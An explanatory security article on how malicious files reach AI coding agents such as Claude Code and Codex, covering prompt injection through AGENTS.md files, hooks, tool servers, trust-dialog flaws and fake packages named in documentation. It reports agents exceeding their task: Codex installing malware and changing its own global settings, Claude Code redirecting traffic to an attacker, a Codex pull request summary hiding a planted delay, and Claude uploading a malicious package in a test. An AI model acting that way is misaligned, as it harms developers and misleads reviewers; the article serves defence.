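# How malicious files reach AI coding agents on developers' machines, and how to reduce the risk

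## Why can a file give orders to an AI coding agent?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to finish a software task. Common examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent does the work, usually on the developer's own computer and with the developer's permissions. Other people wrote much of what the agent reads as it works, such as a project from the internet, a library's manual or a colleague's notes. An instruction planted in such material can steer the agent as if the developer had typed it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is one of several ways a malicious file can do harm on a developer's machine.

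### The working loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run anything on its own. The harness assembles the text for the model and acts on the model's output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how Codex does this, and other agents work in much the same way.

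The model receives the developer's typed request after several other pieces of text: a system prompt with general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the enforced limit on what the agent's commands can reach), "user instructions" that Codex gathers from several places, and a note of the current folder. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user, and then assistant, which is the role of the model's own replies. All of this text then becomes one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model works on.

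The model continues that sequence with either a reply to the developer, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. Suppose the developer asks the agent to add a diagram to the project's README, the document that usually introduces a project. The model first requests to read the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output (here, the README's text) to the sequence, and sends the longer sequence back to the model. The model might then request an edit, which the harness makes before appending the result too. According to Bolin, a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

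A model's context is all the text it has before it at a given moment. In Claude Code, this includes the conversation, file contents, command output and any instructions the harness has loaded, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Text tends to stay in the context. In Codex, for example, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so earlier text remains unless the harness has replaced it with a summary to save room.

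According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run. The settings determine whether a human reviews each command first. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the developer.

### A note about headings

Suppose a team wants every source file to open with a short heading stating its purpose. Someone adds this rule to the project's AGENTS.md, a text file that many coding agents load automatically. A developer then asks the agent for a function that converts dates, without mentioning headings. The agent writes the function in a new file that opens with the heading.

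OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex normally reads such files before it does any work and joins them into the prompt. The sentence about headings was therefore in the context when the model produced the new file. Vendors intend these files to hold such instructions. OpenAI's sample rules include a style check before each pull request (a proposal to merge changes), and Anthropic suggests indentation rules for CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file in Claude Code. The contents of CLAUDE.md reach the model as a user message, the same role as the developer's typed words. Anthropic says Claude tries to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

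If the developer instead downloads the project from a stranger, who wrote the line about headings, and agrees to open it, the agent still adds the heading. A harmful instruction would take the same route: the file enters the context, the model produces the action as part of the job, and the harness carries it out. The model may refuse, as current models often do when a request looks suspicious, but that refusal depends on what the line asks for. The loading step treats the stranger's line the same way as the team's.

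Planted text also doesn't have to look like an attack. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can contain no program code, and that an agent may mistake a neutrally worded sentence for an ordinary project requirement. Such text is hard for virus scanners to detect because they look for known patterns in code. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a file in Google's VirusTotal collection that instructed agents to send out the user's credentials. It had been active for nearly two months without a single detection.

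### Data and instructions in one stream

Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites build database queries in a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers found that they could type pieces of SQL into a web form and have the database execute them. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

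That cure can't be applied to a language model, because the model doesn't separate data from instructions. It only predicts the next token in a sequence, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Training a model to favour real instructions, or marking outside material as data, adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an attacker can trick into using rights the attacker lacks.

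Vendors train models to respect a hierarchy of roles, in which a model should use a tool's output as information and never follow it as a command. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a review from June 2026, describes role labels and delimiters as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

 The hard part, according to the survey, is to make such labels change what the model does.

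Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally distinguish roles such as "user" and "tool output". They wrapped each of a set of web passages in five different role labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then tested it on text written in the style of a user. With the correct label, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 99.7 percent for one model. With the tool output label, style still outweighed the label, and the classifier gave "user" 87.6 percent and "tool output" 9.3 percent. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where measured confusion was lowest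 to 70 percent where it was highest.

Models don't obey everything they read. In another of the team's tests, which planted a plain command on a web page, all but one of the models complied in at most 2 percent of runs. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models recognise familiar attacks rather than the source of the text, and they cite work in which human testers who could adapt their attempts got past nearly every defence. If they are right, a good score on a standard test is weak evidence that a model will resist a new kind of attack.

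### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types something to override the application maker's rules. An example is a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions.

In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the application directly, but leaves text where a model working for someone else is likely to read it. The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). Its experiments on Bing's GPT-4-based chat and code-completion tools are now dated, but the paper already identified code imported from repositories as a route for the attack, and compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary program code.

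In 2023, that was still mostly a comparison for coding tools. If planted text misled a completion tool, the result was a bad suggestion that the programmer could decline. An agent can run the command itself, so Liu and colleagues class the problem as one of system security and no longer only model safety. The attacker also gains the victim's access. Google Cloud warns customers that coding agents generally run with all their user's privileges and may mistake data for instructions.

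### What a developer's machine gives access to

Most programs include code that their developers didn't write. A team usually keeps a project's files and their history in a repository, shared through a service such as GitHub. The project relies on dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that a tool downloads from a public registry, such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A build server tests and packages the project and often publishes the result, perhaps to a registry where other projects pick it up as a dependency. These suppliers and users make up the software supply chain. Everyone in the chain runs code from people earlier in it, and hardly anyone reads all of that code.

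A developer's machine holds credentials for other systems in the software supply chain. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, one piece of malware in a 2026 campaign collected access tokens for GitHub and npm, keys for remote computers, cloud credentials and the secrets of build servers. Some of these let the holder publish software under the developer's name. The campaign used one compromised account and one build pipeline to deliver 32 altered packages to developers.

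Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), now searches 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The following month, a version that could harvest credentials and republish compromised packages appeared in a package, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). An agent with the developer's rights may be able to reach the same credentials, so an instruction that misleads one agent can affect people who have never used one.

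### Persuasion, program starts and ordinary malware

Reports on attacks against coding agents often fail to distinguish three mechanisms that need different remedies. The note about headings is an example of one, the persuading file. Its text has an effect only if the model reads it and takes the requested action. The result can differ between models and between runs, so researchers measure how often agents comply.

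The team could also use a program-starting file to get its headings. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after each edit. Anthropic recommends hooks for rules that must hold, because they run regardless of what the model decides. Hooks in a malicious settings file do too. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes tests in which projects ran their own code in Codex and in Claude Code once the user had marked the folder as trusted. The code ran before the first prompt, without any response from the model or request to approve a command.

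An earlier bug in Claude Code could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust dialog in versions before 1.0.111, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability records of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. A model with perfect judgment would not have prevented either problem, because the model played no part in them. Settings can also do damage without starting a program. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found files that sent Claude Code's traffic through a third party's server.

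Ordinary malware in a package can infect a machine whether a developer or an AI agent installs it. In 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published versions with one extra dependency. The dependency's only purpose was to run an installation script that put a remote-control program on the developer's machine, as VentureBeat (2026) reported. The attacker used a long-lived access token and bypassed the project's normal publishing process, according to UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*.

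An attack can involve an AI product's name, or be discussed as prompt injection, without giving a model any orders. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, describes an extension that surveyed the victim's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it. The headline names two AI products, but the extension was conventional malware under a familiar name. Liu and colleagues include the trust-dialog bug among their examples in an article about prompt injection, although it didn't involve persuading a model.

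Some attacks use more than one mechanism. A skill, a folder of instructions that teaches an agent a task, can include scripts as well as text. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk in which 91 percent of the confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with traditional malware. Even if the model ignores the planted text in such a skill, the script can still do harm if the developer runs it.

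## Which files do agents trust, and when does that trust begin?

AGENTS.md is one of the files that a coding agent or editor loads automatically when someone opens a project. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, writing in May 2026 for VirusTotal (Google's service for checking suspicious files) and Google Threat Intelligence, sort these files into four groups: what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends. All four have legitimate uses, which is why tools load them so readily. Much of the risk depends on timing, because asking "do you trust this folder?" helps little if the tool has already acted on the folder's contents.

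### Four groups of files

Some project files can start programs. A web team might keep a task file in its project so that the editor launches a test server whenever a colleague opens the folder. In March 2026 someone submitted a task file to VirusTotal from a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Opening that project in an editor could download and run code from GitHub. No scanner flagged the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has confirmed that it was malicious. The downloaded code resembled code from campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korean groups, which lure IT workers with technical tests.

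Files that instruct are the persuading files from the previous section: skills, and files such as AGENTS.md that hold a team's rules, like the note about headings. They can be long. By default, Codex takes up to 32,768 bytes of AGENTS.md, or roughly 5,000 words of English, into its first instructions, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. Since the start of 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra have seen a steady rise in skill files with risky or malicious instructions, though they caution that not all of them were harmful. One skill taught an agent to gain higher privileges on Windows and steal credentials, but included a notice restricting it to authorised use. Security testers do that kind of work legitimately, so we can't tell from the text alone what its author intended.

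Some files determine which outside tools and services the agent connects to. A team might add an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol) so that everyone's agent can look things up in the test database. These files can also set the address of the model service, which a company may do to send all its traffic through its own gateway. The settings files that redirected Claude Code's traffic are of this kind. Whoever runs the server receiving the redirected traffic could read prompts and source code, and could send altered answers back to the agent. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't show that the two services they found had done so.

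The last group, files that extend, consists of add-ons for editors and browsers, such as one that adds support for a programming language. One fairly harmless example is a testing extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that still contained protest code from 2022 about the invasion of Ukraine. The code writes an empty file with a political title. But it came from a package written by someone else, and no scanner had flagged the extension more than a week after it was submitted to VirusTotal.

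The groups overlap. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra list hooks under the files that connect, although hooks also start programs. Connecting to an MCP server that runs on the developer's own machine likewise means starting a program. A product can therefore guard one of these routes carefully and leave another open.

### From opening the folder to the first request

When a developer downloads a project and starts an agent in its folder to fix a bug, the agent does several things before the developer types a request. It gathers information about the project, such as recent changes and the tools the project uses. It loads instruction files and settings files, and starts any tool servers that they define. At some point it also asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

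When a user approves a folder, the tool records that approval, which many products call workspace trust, and then loads the folder's instructions and settings. Ideally, the tool asks for approval before anything from the project can take effect. This is hard to arrange because even gathering information can involve running other programs, which may read settings from the project.

Claude Code had several such flaws in 2025, all since fixed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), its check for the installed version of Yarn, a package manager, could run code from the project before the user had answered the trust question. Another start-up command included a value from the project's settings for Git, the program that keeps a project's history, and a malicious value could run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025). Copying a project's whole folder also copies the previous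 owner's Git settings, though downloading it through Git normally doesn't.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three more problems, each at a different point in the sequence. The first involves hooks. They gave a project a hook that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, and the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the trust dialog. They had expected a second prompt because the dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission" and Claude Code normally asked before it ran a command.

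Claude Code did ask before running a folder's files, but its dialog, "Do you trust the files in this folder?", didn't make clear that answering yes let Claude Code run those files without asking again, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the warning in August 2025.

The researchers then examined tool servers and found CVE-2025-59536, the flaw in the trust dialog mentioned earlier. The new warning also covered tool servers, but a project's settings could approve the project's own servers in advance. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust question, before the user could read it. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Since then, a project's servers can't start until the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain.

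The flaw's official record, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), gives it a severity of 8.7 out of 10. Users with automatic updates received the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

The third problem could expose the developer's API key, a credential for the model service, without running a program. Claude Code was already contacting Anthropic's servers while the trust question was on the screen, and a project's settings could change the address it contacted. The first request would then send the key to the new address. The researchers also showed that someone with such a key could access files that the developer's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. In December 2025 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it sends no requests until the user confirms trust.

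### What can run after a yes

Even when an agent first asks whether to trust a project, that leaves open how much a yes permits. Datadog Security Labs examined this in its 2026 study of what runs between trust and the first prompt. By then, OpenAI had stopped Codex from loading hooks in untrusted projects (version 0.122.0). From version 0.129.0, Codex also recorded a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed it. Datadog asked whether a malicious project could get the same result without a hook.

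Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, a timeline of test results, describes how a project's settings caused programs to run in both Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on a Mac. In Codex, the settings defined a local tool server, which Codex started when the trusted project opened, although neither the user nor the model had asked for it. In Claude Code, the settings caused one of the agent's own start-up checks to run a program stored in the project instead of the usual one.

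Unlike in CVE-2025-59536, the user had already agreed to trust the project. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers to open only projects they trust, and by that standard the products did what the user had allowed. But the study shows that reading a project's hooks and skills, a common precaution, isn't enough to establish that nothing will run, because editor tasks, tool servers, container settings and ordinary program files can also start code. An attacker needs only one of these, so a reviewer has to find them all.

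The study doesn't measure how often attackers use these routes, and Datadog is developing a product to detect them. Neither limitation much affects the conclusion, because one working example is enough to show that the precaution fails. Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. Someone who wouldn't run that script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable sandbox without sensitive credentials.

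### What an approval covers

Codex's review of hooks is stricter than asking once whether to trust the folder, but it covers only a hook's definition, not the script the hook runs. For example, a developer might read and approve the definition of a hook that runs a formatting script after every edit. If an attacker later compromises a colleague's account and changes the script, the definition and its fingerprint stay the same, so Codex doesn't ask for approval again. Even if the developer had checked the script before approving the hook, that check would have covered only the version they read.

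Tool servers have the same problem. The user approves a name and a command, or an address, and someone else maintains the program behind it. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't security-audit any MCP server. Even a legitimate server can pass on text that a stranger wrote. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states that trusting a publisher or connecting a server doesn't establish that every result from its tools is safe.

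Approval of a folder has a similar limit, because it remains in effect when the folder's contents change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's trust in a repository covers everything except other repositories nested inside it. Outside a repository, trust extends to subfolders, although some permissions still require approval of the exact folder. A Downloads folder is therefore a poor one to approve, because new files keep arriving there. In a repository, an update from GitHub can replace any of the files the developer looked at without ending the approval.

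Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how a careful person could run into this. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts its folder because it holds the maintainer's own code. Months later, a stranger proposes a bug fix, and the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's version and opens Claude to review it. The maintainer answered the trust question months earlier, when the folder held different files.

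Files can also change while the agent is running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the current session, including changes to hooks and permissions. Checking the files before starting the agent therefore isn't enough if another program can write to them.

Malware has already exploited trust that developers gave earlier. Tenable reports that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searched developers' home folders for the configuration files of AI coding tools and added a hook to each one it found, so that the malware ran whenever the developer started a session. A prompt asking whether to trust the project wouldn't have stopped this, because those files belong to the user rather than the project. Codex, for example, loads the user's own settings and hooks even in a project marked as untrusted, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. Codex's separate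 hook review should still catch a new hook there, since, according to Datadog, it covers all hooks except those in configuration that an organisation manages.

### How current products handle trust

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't approved. Until they accept, it ignores project rules that would let actions run without a prompt and project settings that would give it access to more folders. The dialog lists these rules and settings. Rules that only restrict the agent apply immediately. Anthropic's documentation described this behavior as of October 2026. It addresses part of the 2025 complaint, since users can now see some of what they would allow by accepting.

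Project tool servers need a separate approval in interactive sessions, and a downloaded project can't supply that approval itself while the folder is untrusted. Until Anthropic tightened this again in version 2.1.207, an approval in a local settings file could count even in a folder the user had never trusted, as long as Git wasn't tracking the file. Claude Code has to run Git to check whether such a file is the user's own, and it now waits until the user trusts the folder before doing so, which seems sensible after the start-up flaws of 2025.

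These checks depend on someone being there to answer them. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script, the trust question never appears and the project's tool servers load without approval. An automated job that reviews strangers' pull requests could easily run this way. Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what such a run may execute in a repository they didn't write, and offers start-up options that exclude some or all of the project's configuration.

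Codex loads a project's settings, hooks and rules only if the user trusts the project. As of May 2026, OpenAI's list of what Codex skips in untrusted projects didn't include AGENTS.md. IBM's coding agent, Bob, doesn't read AGENTS.md or a project's custom rules until the user trusts the folder, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. That gives more protection against automatically loaded files with text meant to persuade the agent, but it doesn't protect against a README that the agent opens later as it works.

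GitHub Copilot in VS Code relies on the editor's trust setting. Microsoft advises opening unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode, which limits features that could run a project's code, and checking tasks, hooks and tool-server commands before granting trust. Once the user grants trust, the project's tool servers can start without a second prompt, which someone used to Claude Code might expect.

VS Code can also run Claude and Codex, and Microsoft warns that a setting for one agent may not protect another. The same caution applies to Cursor, which is built on VS Code's open-source code but has its own defaults.

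Some users may never be asked whether they trust a project. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, can ask for approval before loading a project's configuration, but this feature was off by default as of August 2026, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Users have to turn it on in their own settings.

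## How do files from untrusted sources reach an agent?

A trust dialog can cover only files that are already on the computer. Most of those files arrive because somebody wanted them. For example, a developer might download a project to try it out or take a coding test for a job, or an agent might read a manual to find out which package to install. But in one case, a security company found a file in a customer's Downloads folder and nobody knew how it had got there.

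### Coding tests for job applicants

Employers often send applicants for programming jobs a small project to fix or extend at home. Attackers can easily disguise malicious files as one of these projects, because applicants expect a stranger's code, have a good reason to run it, and probably don't want to accuse a possible employer of sending malware.

The task file submitted to VirusTotal in March 2026, from a folder labelled as a coding challenge, fits this pattern. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that Google Threat Intelligence has linked the file to a threat actor it tracks, but they don't name the actor. The file downloaded code that the attackers had disguised as legitimate software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors.

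So a real attacker made this file, but Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't report any victims. The person who submitted it could have been an applicant who lost data, an applicant who became suspicious in time, or a researcher.

An applicant who avoided AI tools would have been no safer, because the editor runs the file's commands without involving a model. Looking at code before deciding whether to run it is sensible, but it doesn't help in an editor that starts a project's tasks automatically, because opening the project to read it also runs those tasks. Reading the project on a website such as GitHub avoids this, and VS Code's Restricted Mode mostly does too.

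VirusTotal's Code Insight, a tool that uses AI to work out what a file would do, flagged the task file when ordinary scanners didn't. Google sells this kind of analysis, and its staff chose the example. One detection doesn't show how often the tool misses malicious files or raises false alarms.

### Unfamiliar repositories

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how an attack can succeed even when a cautious developer reads every file in a project before running anything. Hall and Engelbrecht wrote it for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems.

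Two researchers prepared a project and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code followed the setup instructions, and the setup downloaded malicious code from outside the repository. This gave the researchers control of the computer with all the developer's permissions, including access to any credentials in the session's environment. The setup looked normal on the developer's screen.

This was a demonstration with no real victims. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give a success rate, so we know that the attack can work but not how reliably.

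The repository contained no malicious code, so a person or scanner looking for it would have found none. Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch such a project. That is slightly overstated, since the step that fetched content from an outside source was visible. But a reviewer who noticed that step couldn't have told from the repository what it would fetch, and whoever controlled the source could change the content later without touching the project.

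Refusing every project that fetches something during setup isn't realistic, because most projects have dependencies to install.

The agent played a fairly modest part in this demonstration, because a developer who followed the same instructions by hand would have run the same code. The main difference was that no person had a chance to hesitate partway through. Hall and Engelbrecht class the demonstration as indirect prompt injection, but the developer had asked for a working project, and running the setup was an ordinary way to provide one.

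Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. That would help, but a routine installation can involve hundreds of packages, and few people read a list that long before approving it. They also advise developers to treat the setup instructions and scripts in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code, whatever an AI tool recommends, which is easier to do. Datadog Security Labs compared trusting a project to running its setup script. Asking an agent to get a project running goes further than trusting it, because the agent will normally run that script.

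### Documentation that names the wrong package

Agents also fetch material that no developer has chosen. An agent that needs a library may look up the maker's documentation and follow the installation instructions. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which briefly describes a product and often gives exact installation steps, so that agents don't have to work through the whole manual. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* compares the file to a README written for agents.

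In August 2026 researchers from the firm Pandex reported that some of these files name packages that don't exist. They examined 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 such files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, which credits Ars Technica for the story. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565 files and 237 faulty references. The 237 references might all come from the 120 files, since one file can contain several, but one of the two file totals is probably a misprint.

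An attacker can supply a malicious file without breaking into a website, by claiming a package or domain name that appears in documentation but that nobody owns. A company may rename a package before release and leave the old name in the manual, or an employee may mistype it. Sometimes a firm closes and its domain name lapses. A language model may also have written the documentation and made the name up.

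The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that sent them a signal when installed. The first signal came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar writes that signals from a Fortune 500 company began in less than an hour and that a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had all installed the packages.

The test involved real documentation and real companies, and the researchers supplied only the packages. Tom's Hardware reports that they also found one name that somebody had already used to distribute real malware.

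The very quick first signal may not have come from an agent, or from anyone who wanted the package, because security companies automatically install new packages to examine them. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an example documented by Anthropic. During a test, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on the public registry. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner. Pandex did identify particular agents and companies, so it presumably had more evidence than the signal alone.

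People trust official documentation because they trust the company that publishes it. Here the company was honest, but trusting it was not enough, because whoever registered the name decided what the agent would install. The case also differs from indirect prompt injection. Nobody had planted an instruction, so even a strong ability to detect planted text would not have helped the model.

TechRadar recommends that companies clean up their documentation, as agents are unlikely to stop following it soon. That's sensible, but an agent may install a package because of an outdated file that belongs to an unrelated company, and the developer running the agent can't correct that file.

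By TechRadar's count, about 1.5 percent of the files had a reference of this kind. Deliberate attacks through llms.txt files appear to be much rarer, so neglect looks like a bigger problem than malice for this route, at least for now. Common Crawl archives large parts of the public web, and its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports prompt injections in only a few of 584,107 llms.txt files. A single plugin produced two thirds of those files, so many site owners may never have read their own.

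### The Downloads folder

The security company Forever reported a different kind of case in *Markdown Is the New Executable* on 22 October 2026. An alert on a customer's machine showed that Forever's software had stopped a coding agent from installing an npm package that security researchers already knew to be malicious. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. npm has since removed the package, according to Markovic's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

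Blocking a known package is routine, but Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, looked further because the request came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, rather than from a code repository or a dependency. The agent was following the file's instructions. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes and was aimed at Codex. Nobody knew how it had got there.

The software stopped the installation before any code ran, so the case shows an attempted attack but no theft. It is still unusually direct evidence, because the malicious instruction file was on a customer's computer and an agent had begun to follow it.

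Forever's explanation is that a website could have put the file there. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder under a name it chooses, without a click or any approval from the visitor. Weizman and Samet delivered a file this way in their own test. Their summary for managers goes further, describing a website quietly placing such a file on an employee's computer and saying that the company caught this on a real customer's machine. The company found the file there but did not establish that a website had placed it. Forever's account does not rule out that the file came from an archive the user unpacked or from other malware on the computer.

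The case undermines two reasonable beliefs about computers. The first is that a text file is harmless until somebody does something with it. Operating systems require the user's approval before running a program from the internet, but not before opening plain text, because text doesn't run. Markdown, the format of AGENTS.md, is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. When an agent treats that text as instructions, the file can have much the same effect as a program, and no warning appears.

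People also expect a folder they work in to stay as they left it. Markovic reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI's May 2026 list of what Codex skips in untrusted projects didn't include AGENTS.md, so this condition may be newer than the list or less strict than it sounds. Forever calls Downloads the one folder that the web can write to on its own. Updates from GitHub also change trusted folders, but somebody has to request them. Forever adds that agents now do some of the browsing themselves, so a file may arrive when nobody is at the screen.

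Weizman and Samet then tested how often the attacker's file would work by opening Codex in the folder that held the file and giving it a task. Markovic reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90 percent of attempts, though in most of the testing the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opens a calculator. They ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer cut off from the real one).

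Before installing the package, Codex changed its own settings for the whole computer. Every later Codex session, in any project, would have run the attacker's command, so deleting the file from Downloads would not have been enough to clean up the machine.

The researchers had no attacker's file to test on Claude Code, so they wrote their own CLAUDE.md. The file contained instructions to change a setting so that Claude Code would send its requests to a server an attacker controlled. Each request carries the login token that keeps the user signed in, so the attacker would get that token. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses ones that look wrong, but it made this one about half the time.

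These two figures can't be used to rank the products because they come from different files, with instructions to take different actions. The Codex figure is for a file that somebody had used in a real attack. The Claude Code figure is for the approach that worked for the researchers, who found Claude much harder to fool and had presumably dropped some approaches that failed. A real attacker might succeed less often than they did on a first attempt, but more often with persistence.

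Forever sells software that monitors coding agents, so it benefits if customers think the danger is large. It is also the only source for the case, since Markovic relays its findings. I put more weight on the file and the tests than on the company's estimates of how many people are exposed.

 

By Forever's count, about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Those customers are companies, and a company may be counted if just one employee runs an agent there, so the share of developers who do it could be far smaller.

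Forever also tells managers that the attack works without anyone making a mistake, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because their agents behave as intended. But the user does have to start an agent in Downloads, and for Codex the folder must already be trusted. Moving a project into its own folder before starting the agent there avoids this route.

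## How can packages, skills and extensions carry malicious instructions?

Developers who keep projects out of the Downloads folder still install other people's packages, skills and extensions. Most come from public registries or marketplaces where almost anyone can publish, and they usually run with the developer's permissions.

### A package that rewrites the agent's instructions

In July 2025, security testers at NVIDIA told OpenAI that a malicious package could redirect Codex by changing a project's AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the test. The team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it and printed a greeting, then asked Codex to change the greeting. While Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, a build step ran the library's code, which wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project.

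Codex followed the new file and added an unrequested five-minute delay to the start of the program. The planted instructions also covered how Codex should describe its work, and its pull request summary omitted the delay. The code that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so a developer who ran the program would soon have noticed something was wrong. A real attacker would presumably choose a less obvious change.

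NVIDIA acknowledges that the attack works only if the malicious package can already run code. OpenAI asked what the attack added to the ordinary risk of a compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay among the changed lines. NVIDIA replied that an attack that uses a model can adapt to its target, and that manual review has limits. On 19 August 2025 OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing model services already made possible. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that assessment fair, but still thinks agents add something new to the problem.

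### What an attacker gains by steering the agent

OpenAI's answer is convincing for the particular harm in NVIDIA's test, because a library is part of the finished program and this one could have caused the delay itself. Malicious code on a developer's own machine can also read credentials, alter source files and send data out without an agent's help. Steering the agent doesn't give the code any further permissions on that machine.

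Malicious instructions to an agent can make the damage from a package last longer. When a team discovers a malicious package and removes it, the package's own code disappears from the product, but any line the agent has written into the team's code stays until somebody finds it. An altered AGENTS.md on a developer's machine would also stay and influence later sessions. Ordinary malware leaves things behind too, but people cleaning up after an attack might not think to check a text file of coding guidelines.

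A package that steers the agent can also cause damage outside a sandbox. In an isolated environment without internet access, the package itself can do little to anyone outside, but the agent's work is meant to leave that environment as a pull request, which a colleague may merge. The package could edit the source files itself, but the agent might not include those edits, whereas an agent that follows planted instructions can fit the change to the surrounding code. OpenAI's point about existing model services is presumably that malware could get the same help directly from a language model. That would require an internet connection, which Codex didn't have in this test.

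The misleading summary is probably the most practical concern, because reviewers use summaries to decide how closely to read the code. Anyone who read the changed lines could still see the delay, but it would be easier to miss in a change to forty files than in a change to one greeting. NVIDIA tested one scenario on a 2025 version of Codex and gives no success rate, so we can't tell from its result how often a current agent would comply.

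Real attackers who can already run code seem to find agents' files worth changing. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, for example, added hooks to them. Those hooks are evidence that attackers want a lasting foothold, but not that they have used agents to mislead reviewers.

### How many skills are malicious?

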